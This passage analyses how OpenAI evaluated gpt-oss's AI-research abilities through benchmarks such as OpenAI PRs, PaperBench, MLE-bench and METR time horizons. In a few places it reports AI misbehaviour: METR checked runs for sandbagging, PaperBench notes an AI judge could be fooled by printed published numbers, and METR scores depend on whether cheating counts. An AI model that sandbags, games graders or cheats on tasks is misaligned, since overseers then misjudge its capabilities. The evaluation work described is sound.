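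OpenAI also did not publish a human score for this test. The *gpt-oss model card* includes a human baseline for one of its biology tests, set by 12 experts with doctorates. OpenAI could have asked some of its engineers to attempt pull requests from other teams, with only the prompt and a single try. They would probably have failed some too. The employees who wrote the original changes knew the background and could usually correct their work after a colleague reviewed it.

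All-or-nothing grading makes the scores harder to interpret. They can understate a model's usefulness, because a patch that fails one test out of ten counts the same as an empty file, even though it may save an engineer most of the work. They can also overstate it, because a patch that passes may need rewriting before a team will accept it, as METR found with public projects. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which effect is larger.

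Even so, a score near 37% is some evidence that gpt-oss-120b was below High. In each task, someone had already worked out and written down what to change, and the model still failed about six times in ten. A mid-career engineer who needed that much correction on well-described jobs would not be considered strong. A human score on the same tasks would make the evidence much better.

### The case for and against secrecy

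Private tasks are harder to memorise than public ones, as long as OpenAI doesn't train its models on its internal code. The company doesn't say whether it does. It had a good reason not to train gpt-oss on this code, since anyone could download the weights and try to extract it.

Outsiders cannot inspect the private tasks or rerun the test, so they cannot look for grading faults as they did with SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI could make the test easier to judge, without revealing any code, by publishing the number of tasks, the error margins and a rough breakdown of the kinds of code change.

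Other organisations can run a similar test on a few hundred of their own old pull requests and count how many gpt-oss reproduces. They would know the number of tasks and the scaffold, but the result would not show how OpenAI's researchers would fare with the model.

### Later use

OpenAI continued to report the test for its closed models. After April 2025 the text of the system cards gives only rankings and comparisons:

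| Model | Result on OpenAI PRs |
|---|---|
| o3 | 44% |
| o4-mini | 39% |
| ChatGPT agent | no figure in the text |
| gpt-oss models | two points below o4-mini |
| gpt-5-thinking | highest score to that date |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | above GPT-5.1 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | same as GPT-5.2-Thinking |

Surprisingly, GPT-5.2-Codex, the coding specialist, did no better than the general model on OpenAI PRs, which consists entirely of coding. By then OpenAI had dropped SWE-bench Verified from its self-improvement tests but kept OpenAI PRs, alongside three others. From these four tests, OpenAI concluded that it could rule out the model having the ability of a mid-career research engineer. It had made a weaker claim about gpt-oss, saying only that the model fell below the indicative thresholds.

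OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) uses a test called Monorepo-Bench instead of OpenAI PRs. A monorepo is a single repository that holds the code for many projects. The procedure is almost identical. The model starts from the code before a change, follows a human-written prompt and has to pass hidden tests. The card again calls the system that edits the files "the agent". It classes the tasks as software engineering and research engineering, which fits them better than "ML research", and it omits the earlier sentence about automating a research engineer's job.

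GPT-5.4 Thinking scored slightly higher than the models OpenAI compared it with, and the company saw no plausible chance that it would reach High for self-improvement. OpenAI did not say in that card why it had changed the test or whether the tasks were new. Without that information, readers cannot use Monorepo-Bench scores to tell how much OpenAI's later models have improved on gpt-oss.

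## PaperBench: replicating published AI research

In PaperBench, the last of the three tests, a model must rebuild the experiments in a recent machine-learning paper without the original code. Unlike SWE-bench Verified and OpenAI PRs, PaperBench requires the model to run experiments as well as write software. OpenAI published the scores only as a chart, in which the gpt-oss models did not beat o3 or o4-mini. The benchmark's first results show that a model can earn a respectable score without reproducing any of a paper's findings.

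### Rebuilding a paper from its text

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI introduced the benchmark in *PaperBench*. They selected 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), all of which the conference had highlighted as Spotlight or Oral papers. The papers cover 12 topics. One paper, for example, is about predicting which examples a language model will start getting wrong after an update.

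An attempt has four steps:

1. The model receives the paper and an addendum, in which the paper's authors clear up missing details. It does not see the marking scheme.
2. It writes a repository of code, including a script called `reproduce.sh` that should regenerate the paper's results.
3. The testers copy the repository to a fresh machine with one graphics processor and run the script. This makes it harder for a model to pass off numbers it typed in as results.
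4. A second AI model marks the code, the log of the run and the output files.

The model may search the web but may not use the authors' code or anyone else's replication. The researchers scanned the logs for banned web addresses and gave 10 of their 646 runs a score of zero for breaking this rule.

The script in Step 3 could run for up to 12 hours, but the models' scripts finished in 5.5 minutes on average. Few machine-learning papers report experiments that short, so in most submissions the models probably attempted only a small part of the work.

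### Partial credit

Each paper has its own rubric, a tree that divides the replication into smaller and smaller requirements. Two research engineers drafted it, and one of the paper's authors then checked it, a process that took several weeks per paper. They kept dividing until an expert could check each requirement in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these items, of three types:

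- **Code development** (3,674 items): does the code appear to implement a particular part of the method correctly?
- **Execution** (4,076 items): did the script actually carry out a particular experiment?
- **Result match** (566 items): does the output agree with a particular finding, such as a method getting worse when one component is removed?

Each item passes or fails. Every branch of the tree then gets the average of the scores below it, weighted by each part's importance to the paper. The score at the top is the replication score, and a model's overall result is its average across papers.

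Suppose an invented paper claims that models learn better when they see easy examples first, and tests the idea on two datasets. Its rubric gives a weight of 1 to writing the code, 1 to running the experiments and 2 to matching the results. A model writes all the code correctly. It completes the experiment on one dataset, where it finds no improvement, and crashes on the other. Its scores on the three branches are 1, 0.5 and 0, so its replication score is

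$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 0}{1 + 1 + 2} = 0.375,$$

or 37.5%. The model has not replicated 37.5% of the paper's findings. It has replicated none of them.

Partial credit is useful because a safety test should detect progress before a model can do the whole job. If only matched results counted, early models would all have scored close to zero, and nobody could have seen which ones were improving. With partial credit, though, a middling score could come from a model that finishes replicating some papers or from one that writes plausible code for all of them and finishes none.

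### How good is the AI judge?

Experts took tens of hours to grade one attempt, so Starace and colleagues used o3-mini at high reasoning effort as the judge. For each item, the judge receives the paper, the requirement and the relevant files. If the code is too long to read at once, the judge ranks the files by relevance and reads the top ten.

To test the judge, the researchers marked partial replications of five papers by hand and compared the judge's marks with their own. They report an F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's passes that were correct with the share of deserving items that it passed. A perfect judge would score 1, and random marking scored 0.49. o3-mini scored 0.83 at a cost of about $66 per submission, while o1 scored 0.84 at about $830.

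The judge's accuracy depended heavily on the type of item. o3-mini scored 0.94 on matched results and 0.82 on execution, but only 0.72 on code, where the tested models earned most of their marks. It does not seem to have passed code indiscriminately, because Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash received only 5.0% on the code items, though very weak submissions are easy to mark. Some of the submissions used to test the judge were modified versions of the authors' code, which may look quite different from what an AI agent submits.

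A deliberately misleading submission might also fool the judge. When marking a result, the judge sees the script, the log and the output files but not the rest of the source code, so a program that printed the paper's published numbers might get credit. The researchers say they cannot rule out loopholes, and they leave tests with adversarial submissions to future work.

### The first scores and the human baseline

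In the main experiment, each model made three attempts at every paper, with up to 12 hours per attempt. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 21.0%. o1 scored 13.2%, DeepSeek-R1 6.0%, GPT-4o 4.1%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 3.2% and o3-mini 2.6%.

All the models except Claude frequently stopped early, with a message that the work was finished or that they could not solve a problem. The researchers therefore tried a second scaffold that removed the option to stop and prompted the model to work one step at a time. o1 rose to 24.4% and o3-mini to 8.5%, while Claude fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. So which model led depended on the scaffold, though Claude's earlier score is usually quoted as the first best result.

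For the human baseline, the researchers recruited eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning. They made three separate attempts at each of four papers, with participants working on the papers they felt most confident about. They worked part-time over four weeks, with one graphics processor each, and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. After the first week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. One of these ended after 24 hours of work, so the main comparison uses the other three papers. The best attempts at those papers averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, counting time when experiments ran unattended. o1 scored 26.6% on the same three papers.

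At first o1 was ahead because it started writing code while the people were still reading. But it gained little after the first hour, even when the researchers let it run for 36 hours, and the people overtook it after about 24 hours. The researchers concluded that o1 could write a lot of code quickly but could not work out how to improve it.

The comparison somewhat favors the humans, because their score is the best of three attempts while o1's is an average of three. It also covers only three papers. Still, it is the closest thing to a human baseline in any of the three self-improvement tests OpenAI used for gpt-oss, and it shows that a competent engineer shouldn't be expected to score 100%, at least in 48 hours.

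The researchers also broke the scores down by type of item:

| | Overall | Code | Execution | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, first scaffold | 2.6% | 5.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first scaffold | 21.0% | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, second scaffold | 24.4% | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| o1, second scaffold, 36 hours | 26.0% | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| Best human attempts, three papers | 41.4% | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

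o1 behaved much like the model in the invented example. It earned nearly a quarter of the marks and matched essentially none of the results. The best human attempts also got most of their credit from code, but they did far better on results than any of the models. A safety assessment would be more informative with these three columns than with the overall score alone.

### The ten papers used for gpt-oss

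OpenAI tested gpt-oss on a subset of ten papers, each of which needs less than 10 GB of external data. It used high reasoning effort, turned web browsing off and reported pass@1, which on a test with partial credit presumably means the average score from single attempts. OpenAI does not name the ten papers or give the scaffold, the time limit or the number of attempts.

The model card shows the PaperBench results in a chart, without commentary. Its text doesn't include the scores for gpt-oss, o3 or o4-mini, or enough information to work them out. The only relevant statement is the general one that o3 and o4-mini outperformed gpt-oss on every benchmark.

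Even with the numbers, readers could not compare them directly with Claude's 21.0%, because the papers differ so much in difficulty. With the second scaffold, o1 averaged 9.8% on one paper and 46.6% on another. It averaged about 33% on its ten best papers and about 16% on its ten worst, so the choice of papers alone could double a model's score. A random sample of ten would usually give an average between these two, but the spread in o1's scores still implies a standard error of about 3.4 points.

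It is unclear whether the limit on data makes the test easier. Two of the original papers concern simulation-based inference, a branch of statistics in which researchers generate much of their own data, so both should need little outside data. But o1 scored 46.6% on one and 14.8% on the other. Turning browsing off also changes the task, because the model can no longer look up documentation or find the authors' code.

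The card's figure of 8,316 items covers all 20 papers, but OpenAI used only ten. Depending on which ten, the subset has between 1,294 and 7,022 items. The number of items matters less than it might seem, because every paper counts equally in the average and the items within a paper depend on one another, so a model that gets the method wrong can fail hundreds at once.

Scores also vary by chance from run to run. On one paper, o3-mini's three attempts with the second scaffold scored 68.0%, 54.2% and 14.4%. Starace and colleagues recommend several runs per paper for this reason. If OpenAI ran gpt-oss only once on each of ten papers, a small gap between it and o4-mini would be very weak evidence that either model was better.

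### Later results and cheaper versions

OpenAI used the same ten-paper set-up for GPT-5 two days later, and gpt-5-thinking scored highest. In late 2025, GPT-5.2-Codex set a new record among OpenAI's models, at "Extra High" reasoning effort. OpenAI again gave no values in the text. It judged that model to be below the High capability threshold, so by the same standard gpt-oss-120b, which scored lower, was also below it.

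OpenAI later dropped PaperBench from its reports. Its online index of system cards lists a PaperBench section for each of its main agent and reasoning models from ChatGPT agent to GPT-5.2-Codex, but none for GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Thinking or GPT-5.5. Readers therefore cannot use the test to track progress from gpt-oss to OpenAI's 2026 models.

PaperBench is expensive to run, which limits what outsiders can do with it. Starace and colleagues estimated that a 12-hour attempt by o1 cost $400 per paper, or $8,000 for the full set, and that marking the set cost about $1,300 more. They also released PaperBench Code-Dev, which marks only the code items and doesn't run the code. It needs no GPU and costs about $10 per paper to mark.

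*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), which studies a new way to organise knowledge from papers for AI agents, used an even smaller "lite" subset of Code-Dev. It kept o3-mini as the judge and stopped each attempt after an hour, because the original agents had improved little beyond that point. This limit could lower the score of a newer model that works well for longer.

Code-Dev is also a poor substitute for the full test. For o1, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.48. The best-fit line for o1's results predicts a full score of 0.45 times the Code-Dev score, plus 5 points. For a perfect Code-Dev score, it predicts about 50% on the full test, higher than the best human attempts. That is a long extrapolation from noisy data, but it suggests how high a model could score on PaperBench through coding alone.

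### What replication shows about research ability

Turning somebody else's idea into working experiments is a large part of a research engineer's job, so PaperBench is closer to the High threshold than a test of small bug fixes would be. Each paper would take a human expert at least several days to replicate, and the model has to decide what to build first and how to divide its time. Starace and colleagues found that all the agents they tested planned badly for the time available.

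Replication leaves out some of the hardest parts of research, however, because the paper supplies the question, the method, the list of experiments and the expected results. If a replication gives 71% where the paper reports 84%, the gap shows that something is wrong. New research has no published result to compare against, so an engineer has to find out whether a disappointing number comes from a bad idea or a bug. This omission matters most for the Critical threshold, which concerns fully automated research. An assistant at the High level could leave the choice of questions to the researchers but would still have to recognise a suspicious result.

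The choice of papers also favours work that suits a university laboratory. The researchers excluded papers that needed training across several machines, relied on closed models such as GPT-4 or collected new data from people. Much of the research at a company like OpenAI involves at least one of these. The researchers then approached 42 authors and kept the papers of the 20 who agreed to help.

Memorisation is possible here, but it is a smaller concern than on SWE-bench Verified. Almost all the papers have public code. The training data for gpt-oss ends only shortly before the conference, and researchers often post their papers and code months earlier, so the data may include some of both. The public code often covers only part of a paper and lacks the required script, which limits how much memorising it would help. Any help from memorisation would have raised gpt-oss's score, so it cannot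 explain why gpt-oss failed to beat o3 and o4-mini unless those models had memorised more.

Independent evidence suggests that gpt-oss-120b had difficulty getting research code to produce results, even when it did not have to write the code. *GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025)*, a page on Princeton University's HAL leaderboard, reports that the model scored at most 11.11% on the hard level of CORE-Bench, which supplies each paper's code repository.

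## Research tests missing from the model card

Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5 with six tests of AI self-improvement, compared with three for gpt-oss. The additional tests are MLE-bench, SWE-Lancer and OpenAI-Proof Q&A. The GPT-5 card also includes an outside evaluation by METR, the non-profit that had project maintainers review SWE-bench patches. OpenAI reported nothing comparable on gpt-oss's research ability, so the best evidence beyond OpenAI's three tests comes from outsiders who measured the model after its release.

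### Two cards, two days apart

In the table, gpt-5-thinking is the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers.

| Test | gpt-oss card | GPT-5 card | Highest scorer in the GPT-5 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | yes | yes | gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini |
| OpenAI PRs | yes | yes | gpt-5-thinking |
| PaperBench | yes | yes | gpt-5-thinking |
| MLE-bench | no | yes | ChatGPT agent, 9% |
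| SWE-Lancer | no | yes | ChatGPT agent |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | no | yes | gpt-5-thinking, 2% |
| Outside evaluation by METR | no | yes | – |

OpenAI reported a small gain for gpt-5-thinking on all six tests and placed the model below the High threshold. The gain is presumably over o3, the model it replaced, since ChatGPT agent still scored highest on two of them.

OpenAI does not explain in the gpt-oss card why it reported fewer tests. Cost is an unlikely reason. One attempt at each of the 30 MLE-bench competitions that OpenAI used for GPT-5 takes at most 720 hours on a single graphics processor, which is very little for a company that trains frontier models. SWE-Lancer includes interface design, which could be awkward for a model that cannot see images, but that doesn't explain why the other two tests are missing. OpenAI may have expected gpt-oss to score below o3 on all three and decided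 that the results would not change its verdict. It is still surprising that OpenAI left out MLE-bench, because its Preparedness team built the test and the company uses it to track progress towards self-improvement.

### Competing for medals on Kaggle

Kaggle is a website where organisations post datasets and prediction problems, and teams compete to train the most accurate models. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 of these competitions into a test for AI agents. Machine-learning engineers picked them by hand from 586 candidates, according to *AutoMLGen* (2025), and the original prizes totalled $1.9 million.

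An attempt at one competition goes as follows:

1. The agent receives the competition's description and data, along with a computer that has a graphics processor.
2. It usually has 24 hours to study the data, choose a type of model, train it and try to improve it. OpenAI allowed up to 100 hours in some experiments.
3. It submits a file with its predictions for a set of test examples whose answers it has not seen.
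4. Grading software scores the predictions by the competition's own measure and looks up which medal, if any, that score would have won on Kaggle's leaderboard.

The main result is the share of competitions in which the agent earns at least a bronze medal. In one competition, Molecular Translation, the agent must predict molecules' chemical identifiers from rotated pictures of them. A text-only model such as gpt-oss can attempt this by writing and running a program that trains another model to read the pictures.

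In Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 teams, even a bronze medal requires finishing in the top 10%. If 2,000 teams entered and the 200th-place team reached 91.2% accuracy, an agent that reached 91.3% would get a bronze and one that reached 91.1% would get nothing, though the two would be almost equally useful.

MLE-bench requires the agent to produce a trained model that works, whereas PaperBench gives credit for code alone. As OpenAI describes them, neither SWE-bench Verified nor OpenAI PRs requires a working trained model, so an MLE-bench score would have filled a gap in the evidence on gpt-oss.

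The comparison with people is only approximate. *AutoMLGen* notes that MLE-bench splits the data into new training and test sets, so agents and the original teams made predictions for different examples. The teams often had months to work but only the methods of their day, and a competition from 2016 is much easier with the tools of 2025. Many winners have also published their solutions, which may be in a model's training data.

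### Reading OpenAI's 9%

For GPT-5, OpenAI plotted results on 30 competitions that it considered among the most interesting and diverse. It chose them from the tasks with less than 50 GB of data and "<10h", but did not say what the hours measure. They may refer to human effort. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) describes MLE-bench's difficulty classes as low for tasks that take a person under two hours, medium for two to ten hours and high for anything longer. If OpenAI's limit also refers to human effort, it left out the hardest class.

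ChatGPT agent had the highest score, 9%, or fewer than three of the 30 competitions. A single attempt at each would give a multiple of 3.3%, so the figure is probably an average over several attempts. The standard error from the choice of competitions is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09 \times 0.91}{30}} \approx 0.052,$$

or 5 percentage points. If gpt-oss-120b had scored 5%, nobody could have been confident that it was worse than ChatGPT agent.

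In 2024, Chan and colleagues tested o1-preview, a much earlier OpenAI model, with AIDE, a scaffold designed for machine-learning engineering. The model won medals in 16.9% of all 75 competitions. ChatGPT agent was almost certainly more capable, so its lower score probably reflects a different scaffold and a different selection of competitions.

The same problem affects newer results. *MLExpert* (2026) reports scores on MLE-Bench Lite, 22 of the easier competitions, with a limit of 12 hours and 3,000 steps on one Nvidia H200 processor. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol won medals in 77.3% of the competitions with the study's own scaffold and 72.7% with Codex, a difference of one competition. The rise from 9% to 77.3% in about a year is therefore due to both real progress and an easier test.

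*MLExpert* includes nine outside models, but no gpt-oss model. Anyone could run gpt-oss-120b on the same 22 competitions and compare it with those nine. But the result would not be comparable with ChatGPT agent's 9%, because the competitions, time limit and scaffold would differ. A fair comparison would need OpenAI's list of 30 competitions and its scaffold, or a new run of o3 and o4-mini under the same conditions as gpt-oss.

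### Problems that delayed OpenAI's own projects

OpenAI-Proof Q&A tests whether a model can find out why something has gone wrong in research. This is messier than a Kaggle competition, which has a clear goal and a score to improve. The 20 problems come from OpenAI's own work. Each delayed a major project by at least a day and took a team more than a day to solve, and some affected large training runs and product launches.

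The model gets the relevant code and files from the original runs, such as logs and experiment data. It then has to find and explain, for example, a subtle bug or the cause of an odd training metric. In the invented example of the training run that kept repeating its data, the model would have to work out why the error rate fell after every restart. Tasks in OpenAI PRs start only after someone has made this kind of diagnosis.

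gpt-5-thinking had the highest score, OpenAI reports, at 2%. One solved problem out of 20 would be 5%, so this too must be an average over several attempts. Solving one problem in two out of five attempts, and none of the others, would give exactly 2%.

The best model scored so close to zero that the test could hardly have shown whether gpt-oss was better or worse than o4-mini. The test is more informative about the High threshold, because a research engineer who could almost never find the cause of a serious problem would need a lot of help from colleagues. However, OpenAI picked these problems because they had occupied whole teams, so a strong mid-career engineer working alone might fail most of them too.

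SWE-Lancer is less relevant to AI research because it covers commercial software work such as adding features, designing interfaces and fixing bugs. Professional engineers wrote tests that operate the finished application in a browser, as a user would, and reviewers checked each set of tests three times. These tests should catch some patches that would pass SWE-bench Verified but break another part of the program. ChatGPT agent scored highest, but the text of the GPT-5 card doesn't give its score. OpenAI warns that scores may vary significantly between runs because each model got only one attempt per problem.

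### Getting published research code to run

Princeton University's HAL leaderboard has results for gpt-oss-120b on CORE-Bench, a test of whether an agent can reproduce a paper's results with the original code. This should be easier than PaperBench, where the agent has to write the code, but it can still be hard because research code is often badly documented and depends on old versions of other software.

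At the hard level, the agent receives a paper's code, data and instructions, but no ready-made environment to run the code in. It has to install the right software, run the right scripts and answer questions about the output, such as how accurate a particular model was. It gets credit for a paper only if all its answers are correct. The papers come from computer science, social science and medicine, so many have nothing to do with AI.

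gpt-oss-120b scored 11.11% with CORE-Agent, a scaffold made for this benchmark, and 8.89% with a general-purpose one, according to *GPT-OSS-120B*. On the benchmark's 45 test papers, that is five successes and four. The difference between the scaffolds is a single paper, and the standard error of the higher score is nearly 5 points.

Even with that uncertainty, the model failed on the great majority of papers. Some of the questions are about figures, which gpt-oss cannot see unless its scaffold passes them to another model. The runs were also cheap, with the better one costing $4.21, or about nine cents per paper. At the listed price of $0.15 per million input tokens, that buys at most about 600,000 tokens, and an agent normally rereads the whole conversation at every step. Most attempts were therefore probably short, perhaps a few dozen steps, and the model might have scored better with a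 scaffold that kept it working for longer. It is hard to infer much from these scores about the gap to o3 or o4-mini, but they are poor for a prospective research assistant, whose job would include running other people's code.

### How long a task gpt-oss can complete

METR's main measure of AI agents is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the agent spends working. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the tasks include RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems in machine learning, as well as broader software problems and some very short computer tasks.

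To estimate a horizon, METR runs the agent several times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If *h* is the horizon, *t* is the time a person needs for a task and *p* is the agent's chance of success, the curve is

$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \beta \log_2\left(\frac{h}{t}\right).$$

When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero, so *p* is 50%. The number *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

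METR added gpt-oss-120b to its public results on 6 August 2025, the day after the model's release. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a study of how well models keep count, reproduces the horizons alongside the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 31 minutes | 142.0 |
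| o1 | 39 minutes | 142.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 42 minutes | 140.7 |
| o4-mini | 77 minutes | 146.4 |
| o3 | 91 minutes | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 150.0 |

gpt-oss-120b's horizon was a little over half of o4-mini's and less than half of o3's. It was close to that of o1, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The values for o3 and GPT-5 match the rounded ones in the GPT-5 card, 1 hour 30 minutes and 2 hours 15 minutes.

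Doubling a model's time horizon does not double its chance of success. With an illustrative *β* of 0.6, gpt-oss-120b would complete 50% of 42-minute tasks, o4-mini 63% and o3 66%. gpt-oss-120b would complete about 18% of four-hour tasks, and o3 about 30%.

The estimates are also imprecise. For gpt-5-thinking, METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. If the interval for gpt-oss-120b is proportionally as wide, it runs from about 20 to 84 minutes, which includes o4-mini's estimate but not o3's. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than these intervals suggest, because the models attempt largely the same tasks.

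Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another problem when they reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. A rise in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore reflects a much smaller gain in ability than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The horizons of gpt-oss-120b and OpenAI's closed reasoning models in the table are all above this range, where METR's assumption of a steady relationship between task length and difficulty fits better. But for 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

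The tasks are also better defined than most research. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and that the people METR timed were new to the projects. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could complete in two hours. By that standard, gpt-oss-120b had an even chance of completing jobs that would take a newcomer about 40 minutes. A strong research engineer also has to manage work that lasts for days.

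### METR's evaluation of GPT-5

Over three weeks, METR measured GPT-5's time horizon, examined some of the model's private reasoning, and received background information from OpenAI. It also used o4-mini to search 789 runs for signs of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to appear less capable. It found no clear evidence of this.

OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about things METR could not observe, such as whether training had given the model a reason to hide what it could do. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident in the results.

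METR tentatively concluded that gpt-5-thinking was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster. It also thought the model was unlikely to sabotage AI development or to copy itself and survive without human control. It expected these conclusions to hold after some further progress.

A tenfold speed-up is far above OpenAI's High threshold. If every researcher gained an equally productive assistant, the total amount of work would only double. METR could therefore be right about GPT-5 even if GPT-5 had reached High. A similar evaluation of gpt-oss would have given readers an independent opinion, but it would have needed a much lower threshold to settle whether gpt-oss had reached High. For the gpt-oss card, METR only reviewed how OpenAI fine-tuned the model for biology and cybersecurity.

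METR's later work shows how much time-horizon estimates can depend on how cheating is scored. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). METR considers its tasks reliable only up to 16 hours, well below the second estimate. Even the lower estimate is about 16 times gpt-oss-120b's horizon.

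### A larger gap, or a poorer set-up?

On OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss-120b scored close to o4-mini, trailing by 5.7 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2 points on OpenAI PRs. METR's results suggest a wider gap, which would be 13 points on 42-minute tasks under the illustrative curve.

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, *how far behind are open models*, found that the best open models were about four to six months behind the best closed ones on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. It attributes the difference to developers of open models training on benchmark data or on tasks that closely resemble it. This could be true of gpt-oss and SWE-bench Verified, but the smallest gap of all is on OpenAI PRs, which is private.

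Some of the gap may instead come from how outsiders run open models. METR needs a hosting company that won't keep its private tasks, and such companies sometimes introduce small errors that lower a model's scores. METR looks for hosts that run open models correctly, but *how far behind are open models* warns that subtle faults are hard to rule out. Reasoning effort could also matter. The list of horizons gives gpt-oss-120b's setting only as "default", and the model gained almost ten points on SWE-bench Verified when OpenAI raised the effort from medium to high.

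These effects could be large enough to explain the whole difference. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored almost 25 points higher on SWE-bench Verified with a different scaffold. On the illustrative curve, a gain that large would more than triple a model's time horizon. To match o3, gpt-oss-120b's time horizon would only need to a little more than double.

The set-up is unlikely to explain everything, because the order of the models is so consistent. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that runs its own benchmarks, also placed gpt-oss-120b above o3-mini and below o4-mini and o3. The outside tests support OpenAI's ranking and suggest that the gap may be wider than in its own tests, but they don't establish how wide. The main risk to the safety verdict is that a poor set-up hid some of gpt-oss-120b's ability. But a correction large enough to close the gap would bring the model level with o3, which OpenAI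 had already judged to be below High.

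## What OpenAI inferred without a test

OpenAI ran three tests of AI research ability on gpt-oss-120b, but its case also relied on two inferences. The first was that a model scoring no higher than o3 and o4-mini must be below High, because those two models were below High. The second was that further training by outsiders would not change the result, so OpenAI did not fine-tune the model for AI research as it did for biology and cybersecurity. Both conclusions are probably correct, but outsiders cannot tell how much room for error there was, because OpenAI has not published the scores that would have counted as a warning.

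### From o3 and o4-mini to gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI never sets out the comparison with its closed models as a formal argument. Written out, it needs four premises:

1. o3 and o4-mini were below High.
2. gpt-oss-120b did no better than they did on the tests.
3. The tests brought out gpt-oss-120b's abilities as fully as theirs.
4. A model that does no better on these tests would not help OpenAI's researchers more.

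OpenAI decided in April 2025 that o3 and o4-mini were below High. One of its five tests used 97 multiple-choice questions and 18 coding problems from its own job interviews for research engineers. Both models solved nearly all the coding problems, but OpenAI gave this little weight because an interview question takes about an hour. It relied instead on the models' poor results on more open-ended work. That seems reasonable, but it depends on OpenAI's judgement of how far the tests fall short of the job.

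The tests are too imprecise to rank the models with confidence. Chance could easily explain the two-point gap between gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini on OpenAI PRs, and PaperBench can reverse the expected order. In April, OpenAI reported PaperBench scores of 24% for o4-mini, 23% for the older o1 and 18% for o3, which is usually the strongest of the three. But the argument depends only on gpt-oss-120b not being far ahead of the closed models, and a model that was far ahead would very likely have led on at least one of the three tests.

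Scaffolds are a bigger worry. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), a study of how to train coding agents, reports SWE-bench Verified results for several models run with the same simple public scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. o3 solved 58.4% of the tasks and gpt-oss-120b solved 26.0%. In OpenAI's results, the gap was less than seven points.

The likely reason is that the public scaffold suits gpt-oss poorly. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) found in the public logs that gpt-oss-120b had made 860 calls to `apply_patch`, a file-editing tool that the scaffold did not provide. Mavrin concluded that the model had learned to use this tool in training. To find others, Mavrin prompted gpt-oss without any tool definitions and recorded which tools it tried to call. With those tools and the model's native message format, gpt-oss-20b solved 60.4% of the tasks at high reasoning effort and 53.3% at medium, close to the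 60.7% and 53.2% that OpenAI had reported.

Giving two models the same scaffold can therefore be less fair than giving each one the tools it knows. Mavrin's result also suggests that OpenAI brought out most of gpt-oss's ability on SWE-bench Verified, at least for the smaller model. Nobody outside the company can make the same check on OpenAI PRs, because the tasks are private and the description of the set-up is confusing. gpt-oss-120b scored an estimated 37% on OpenAI PRs, against 44% for o3 in April. An unsuitable scaffold would only have to lower its score by a little over seven points to hide a lead over o3.

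Even an accurate pass@1 score leaves out some of what makes a model useful, because it measures single attempts and an inexpensive model can make thousands. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) gave the unmodified gpt-oss-120b 25,600 attempts at a combinatorics problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955. Its best answer improved on the bound found by AlphaEvolve, a system that used Google's Gemini 2.0 models. But on a programming problem, the same number of attempts produced code that took nearly four times as long to run as the best human entry on the same processor. Repeated attempts also help only when the answers are easy to check. So a lower score is good evidence, but not proof, that a model will have less impact.

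OpenAI's framework gives this reasoning some support. According to a footnote, a model that OpenAI distils (trains on another model's outputs), fine-tunes or compresses from one below High will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly. But OpenAI says only that it trained gpt-oss with techniques similar to those behind o3, so the footnote applies by analogy at best. The footnote also concerns models that OpenAI itself modifies, and anyone can modify gpt-oss once its weights are public.

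### Why OpenAI did not fine-tune for AI research

OpenAI's framework suggests fine-tuning tests before releasing a model's weights. In a comment to the NTIA, a US government agency studying open models, OpenAI (2024) had already argued that a rigorous assessment should cover a reasonable range of the changes a malicious party could make, including fine-tuning. OpenAI quoted this passage in the gpt-oss model card.

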